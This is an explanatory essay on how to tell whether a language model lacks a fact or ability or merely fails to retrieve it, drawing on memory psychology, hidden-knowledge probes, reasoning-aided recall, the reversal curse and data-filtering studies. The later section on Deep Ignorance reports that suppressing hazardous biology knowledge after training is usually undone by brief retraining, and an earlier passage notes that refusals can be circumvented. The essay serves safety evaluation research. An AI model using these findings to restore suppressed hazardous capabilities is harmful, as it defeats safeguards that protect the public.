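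Removing demands can also remove what the researcher wants to test. A model asked for a program instead of a list of moves doesn't have to keep track of the disks. Shojaee and colleagues thought keeping track of them was part of what they were testing, while Lawsen regarded writing out the moves as little more than typing. Both could accept all the results and still disagree about whether the models had failed at reasoning. To settle this, they would first have to agree on what A is, and so on which demands belong to it.

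Researchers can also be unfair to machines by overestimating how well people would do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would surely make a slip if they had to write out 255 moves without a set of disks in front of them, but we would not normally say that they didn't know how to solve it. Researchers who use such slips as evidence against a model should give people the same task under the same conditions.

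### What if the model had tried?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed that, roughly, a model is capable of doing something if it would succeed when it tried. We often judge people this way. A swimmer sitting on the beach can still swim, because she would if she tried, and her staying on the sand isn't evidence that she can't.

The proposal helps sort out the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The model that stopped to avoid a long answer was arguably not trying to write the whole solution, so its short list is weak evidence about whether it could have. A model that continued but made a wrong move at move 40 had at least begun to try. Other cases are harder to classify. As the puzzles got harder, the models in the Apple study eventually wrote less working, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They may have been trying less, or they may have had no useful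 way to continue.

It is hard to define trying for a language model. If it means responding to a request for A, then a model that misunderstands the request counts as trying and failing, and the problem of unfair tests remains. If it means doing whatever would lead to success, then no model ever tries and fails, and the proposal is uninformative. Researchers could instead train the model briefly to attempt A, though the training might also teach it how to do A. They might one day identify trying from a model's internal states, but they would need to find a state that occurs when the model tries, whether or not it succeeds.

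Philosophers have also long objected that someone may be unable to try. Someone terrified of spiders would succeed in picking one up if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to. Similarly, a model trained to refuse certain requests might do A perfectly if it tried, but no ordinary request will get it to try. Whether we say it can do A probably depends on why we are asking. A user who wants help today has no use for the ability, but someone assessing the risk that a criminal will get around the refusals has to take it into account.

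A researcher must also decide how often a model has to succeed to count as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of a correct solution, which must be well above zero so that lucky guesses don't count. If a model fails all 128 independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success is below about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. That is enough to show that the model isn't reliable at the task, but it doesn't rule out one success in a thousand attempts, which matters to someone worried about even a single success.

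Even with these details settled, the proposal covers what a model can do, but not why it can't do the rest. All three faulty copies of the family program fail when they try, in whatever sense a program can, to name Cal's grandmother, so none of them has that capability. But only one lacks the fact that Ada is Bea's mother.

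## When a language model gets a fact wrong, is the fact absent or not retrieved?

A person who can't recall a word from a list may have lost it from memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is still stored and accessible if the person can retrieve it under present conditions. Newell's "representation = knowledge + access" makes a similar distinction for programs.

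Tulving and Pearlstone tested 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list of words arranged in categories, such as "professions: engineer, lawyer", and had to remember the words but not the category names. Half of them then wrote down what they could remember on numbered lines, and the other half did so on a sheet printed with the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with the category names recalled more than twice as many words on average as the others, a difference of 19.8 words.

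All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had the names on the first test recalled about as many words as before, but the others recalled more on eight of the nine lists. Some of the words they had failed to write down a few minutes earlier were therefore still in their memory.

A category name could also help someone guess. To check this, Tulving and Pearlstone looked up how often people think of each word when given its category. On one list, students with the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them. If those extra words had been guesses, only about 0.16 of them would have been right, but the students with the names actually got 1.7 more words right.

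Failing to recall something once is weak evidence that it is gone from memory. Koriat (2000) describes another experiment by Tulving, in which people tried to recall the same list three times, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three attempts.

### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

Suppose someone asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it names the wrong band instead of Oasis. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to point out that the model may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it in a form that this question does not bring out. It might, for instance, answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played.

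The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, just as all three faulty copies of the family program printed "don't know" when asked for Cal's grandmother, but the repairs differ. A model that never stored the fact needs more training text or more capacity, while one that can't retrieve it may only need a different prompt or some training in using what it has stored. Correct answers can mislead too, because a model might guess the name Oasis having learnt only that it was a famous band from Manchester, where the club was.

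### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models store more facts than their outputs reveal. They called the difference hidden knowledge. To measure it, they collected right and wrong answers to a question, scored each answer using information from the model, and counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one:

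knowledge score = pairs in the right order / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The researchers compared four ways of scoring an answer. Three used only the model's output probabilities: how likely the model was to write the answer, the same figure adjusted for the answer's length, and how likely the model was to call the answer true when asked. The fourth used a probe, which estimated from the model's internal activations whether the answer was correct.

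One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. With two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there were eight pairs to put in order:

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
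| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and had another language model grade them. They trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

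For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A researcher who counted only correct outputs would have concluded that these facts were missing, so sampling more answers is a poor way to find out what a model has stored.

But the researchers had to supply the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone had avoided relying on recognition tests because such a test gives the person the word and asks only whether it was on the list. Recognition can take much less information than recall. Picking the right author from 20 candidates takes about 4.3 bits of information, while naming one out of a million takes about 20. A model might have learnt only that a novel is Portuguese and fairly old, which could be enough to rank its author first among the candidates but not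 to name him.

A high probe score is therefore stronger evidence against "the model has nothing about K" than against "the model lacks K". A low score is weak evidence that the fact is absent, because Gekhman and colleagues tried one simple kind of probe with one wording of each question, and they say better ways of reading the activations may exist.

### Giving the model the original passage

The internal activations of the largest commercial models are not public, so Calderon and colleagues used only outputs. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had encoded, or stored, a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To find out whether the model knew the fact, they asked it four questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as where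 Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The model answered each item eight times, and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either of the two tasks with the passage, and as known if it passed all four questions without it. They also repeated the four questions with reasoning switched on, so the model could write intermediate text before answering.

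GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11 or 12 per cent. Smaller models did seem to be missing facts. The smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85 per cent, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23 per cent.

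The researchers concluded that the main obstacle for the best models is now recall. Their definitions somewhat exaggerate the role of recall, because passing at least one of two tests is easier than passing all four of another set. Suppose all six tests for a fact were equally hard, and a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each independently. It would count as having encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts but as knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent, even though the passage made no difference. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but the two percentages are still not directly comparable.

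The same arithmetic affects the comparison between popular and obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could recall 84.6 per cent of those from the popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones. The researchers think obscure facts are especially hard to retrieve, and they may be right, but requiring four passes would also widen the gap if obscure facts were just slightly harder in every test.

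Individual facts provide better evidence. If a model usually completes the sentence about the Boardwalk correctly but usually names the wrong band when asked, it has some information that the question does not elicit, but the passage might have made the answer easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but they did not measure how often guessing succeeded. Tulving and Pearlstone had measured this for category names.

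Failure on both tasks with the passage is the relevant evidence for a claim that the model lacks K. It is stronger evidence than a wrong answer to an ordinary question, because the model had wording close to what it probably saw in training. It is still not conclusive, because models that companies had trained to reason could, with reasoning, answer all four questions about some of the facts that the tests had classed as not encoded. The models may have worked those facts out from others, or the tests may have failed to detect facts that were encoded.

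### Recalling more by writing first

Reasoning obviously helps a model with a long calculation, but its benefit is less obvious for a question such as "who was the tenth king of Nepal?". Without a search engine, the model gets no new facts about Nepal by writing for longer. If it then reliably gives the right answer, it must have had the information already and needed more processing to retrieve it.

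Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that let a user switch reasoning on and off. The stored facts are the same in both settings. On two sets of mostly simple factual questions, every model did better with reasoning on. Reasoning also raised the number of questions a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B.

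Lucky guesses can inflate this number, as they can in comparisons of base and trained models, so single-attempt results are easier to interpret. Guessing is especially likely to succeed when the answer is a year. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and the correct year, 2018, with reasoning.

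The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", which contains no facts, repeated until it was as long as the original. Gemini-2.5-Flash still did better than with no reasoning, improving from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length made a difference. On one set, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

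This improvement is hard to explain unless the model had already stored the answers, because the filler gave it only more computation. The researchers think the model can use the extra steps to keep processing the question internally, although they did not identify what it computes during those steps.

Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning also matters. When asked about the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash listed the kings in order and reached the right name. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. The list of earlier kings acted much like the category names on the students' sheets, except that the model had produced the cues itself.

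Cues of this kind can also be false. For one set of questions, the model's final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably lead to both kinds of mistake, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. A model may therefore fail with reasoning on because its reasoning contained a false cue.

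Language models do not always retrieve stored facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, gained 1.1 percentage points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning can train models to recall stored facts more effectively.

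If a model recalls a fact after more processing, that is good evidence that the fact was present, but continued failure may only mean that the processing was the wrong kind. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, so many encoded facts were still not recalled.

### The reversal curse

When testing a model on real facts, researchers rarely know exactly what text it was trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by inventing people and facts about them. They trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, always with the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".

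After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies". When asked questions such as who Uriah Hawthorne was, it gave the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training with the name first produced the opposite pattern, and when the model was then given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Researchers called this failure the reversal curse.

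Models could work out that B is A when "A is B" was in the prompt, so the failure was not one of logic in general. By Newell's account, the model therefore knew both directions, since each follows from the other.

Dietterich's computational closure gives the same result if the model can search its own memory. Suppose a model has learnt what each of 30 invented people did, always with the name first, and someone asks who directed a certain film. The model could list all the names it can produce and recall what each person did until it found a match. This search needs no new facts, and resembles how Soar could recall an object by building descriptions until one fired its recognition rule. The experiment tested direct recall of the name, not whether the model could carry out such a search. We can say that the model lacked a direct route from the film to the director, but the evidence does not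 show that it lacked the fact.

Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son is. This is less clear evidence than the results with invented facts, because GPT-4's training may have included one order far more often than the other, and may also have discouraged it from giving information about private individuals.

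The effect is smaller in current models but has not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of their 13 models recalled encoded facts less often when asked in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, and switching reasoning on reduced the gap from about nine points to two. We can't compare these results directly with the 2023 experiment, because popular Wikipedia facts often appear in both orders somewhere in the training text. That may partly explain the smaller gap, which does not show that a model can now reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

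The reverse direction was no harder than the original when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues took this to mean that the models had stored the association in both directions and could not always recall it. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes "Oasis" among its options, so a model can instead start from Oasis and use the association it learnt in the original direction. It may have stored nothing that leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

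Training methods can change what a model stores. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained partly by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The backwards text trained the models to predict the beginning of a sentence from its end, without adding any new facts.

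### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

A model can also fail to answer questions that ask for a fact in the same direction as its training text stated it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, giving their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half.

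The model had read the biographies of everyone in the test, and its question training had shown it what sort of answer to give. It nevertheless answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A larger model trained for longer did no better. The results changed greatly when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies:

| What the model read | Correct answers about people in the test |
|---|---|
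| One biography of each person | 9.7 per cent |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41 per cent |
| One wording, with the facts in five different orders | 70 per cent |
| Five wordings, with the facts in varying orders | 96.6 per cent |
| One biography of each person, mixed with questions about half of the people | 86.6 per cent |

In the last row, the model was trained on biographies and questions together from the start, so facts can become usable without varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied only the biographies of a group they called celebrities, the model got better at answering questions about everyone else.

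They used probes to find out why. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe did about as well as guessing when it predicted the employer from the activations just after the person's name. It was almost perfect when it used the activations just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learnt to produce each fact from the ones before it, such as "Meta" after a particular birthday, university and subject. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the probe could identify the employer as soon as the name appeared.

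The model trained on one biography of Anya had the fact about her employer, since it could complete the biography correctly. In Newell's design-time sense, its weights held that knowledge because a process could recover it, such as reciting the biography from the beginning and reading off the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model to answer immediately, and it might have done much better if it had recited the biography first. Their results therefore support the claim that the model cannot get from the name to the employer in one step, rather than the claim that it lacks the fact.

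These experiments show that we can't reliably infer what a model can do from what it read in training, or what it has stored from its failure to answer a question. They also make unsuccessful retraining weaker evidence that a fact is absent. If engineers had kept training this model on questions without success, they might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that it had nothing to retrieve.

### Facts left out of the training text

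Researchers who want to study real absence need a model that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that touched on a hazardous area of biology. They wanted to know whether this would make models safer to release, since anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 10 per cent of the documents.

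They compared these filtered models with models trained on the unfiltered data and then trained further to suppress the subject. The further training disrupted the models' internal processing of text about the subject. Filtering and suppression lowered scores on questions about the subject by broadly similar amounts and had little effect on other subjects. An observer could not have told from those scores alone which models had never learnt the facts.

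When the researchers retrained the models on text about the subject to restore the ability, the filtered models still scored low after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo methods that suppress an ability after training. A model that recovers so much faster than one learning the subject from scratch has probably kept most of what it needs.

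The researchers also retrained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text chosen without regard to the subject. The suppressed models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the suppressed models had learned the answers from this text, the filtered models should have learned them too, so the suppressed models must have had the knowledge all along.

The researchers also gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could use it, so they had the processing needed to answer and had lacked only the facts. The suppressed models did badly even with the passage, so their failures without it were no evidence that they lacked K. We would expect the opposite if supplying K always helped a program that had K but couldn't retrieve it.

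A higher score after retraining does not always mean that a model has recovered or learnt facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, and the scores often rose. These documents can't have taught the models the right answers, and the researchers suspect that they instead made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. On the original four-option test, someone could score 46 per cent just by choosing the longest answer. The researchers had removed many questions that were easy to guess, but some clues probably remained.

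Filtering gives the strongest support of the methods in this section for saying that a model lacks K, because it rests on the model's training data as well as on what the model can do. But a filter can miss documents, and K may follow from facts that the filter left in, as Socrates's mortality followed from the facts in Prolog's memory.

Slow relearning is also a matter of degree. Someone who speaks Spanish learns Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, although neither knows Italian at the start. Similarly, a model that recovers quickly may have retained related information that makes K easy to learn. To interpret the speed, researchers need to compare the model with one of the same size trained on similar material without K, which is expensive to train from scratch. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models because the companies don't release the training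 data.

In a few cases, though, we can tell that a model lacks a fact without checking its training data or running any tests. If someone generates a random password after a model's training has ended, and the model has no access to the password or to anything it opens, then no prompt, probe or amount of reasoning could recover it.
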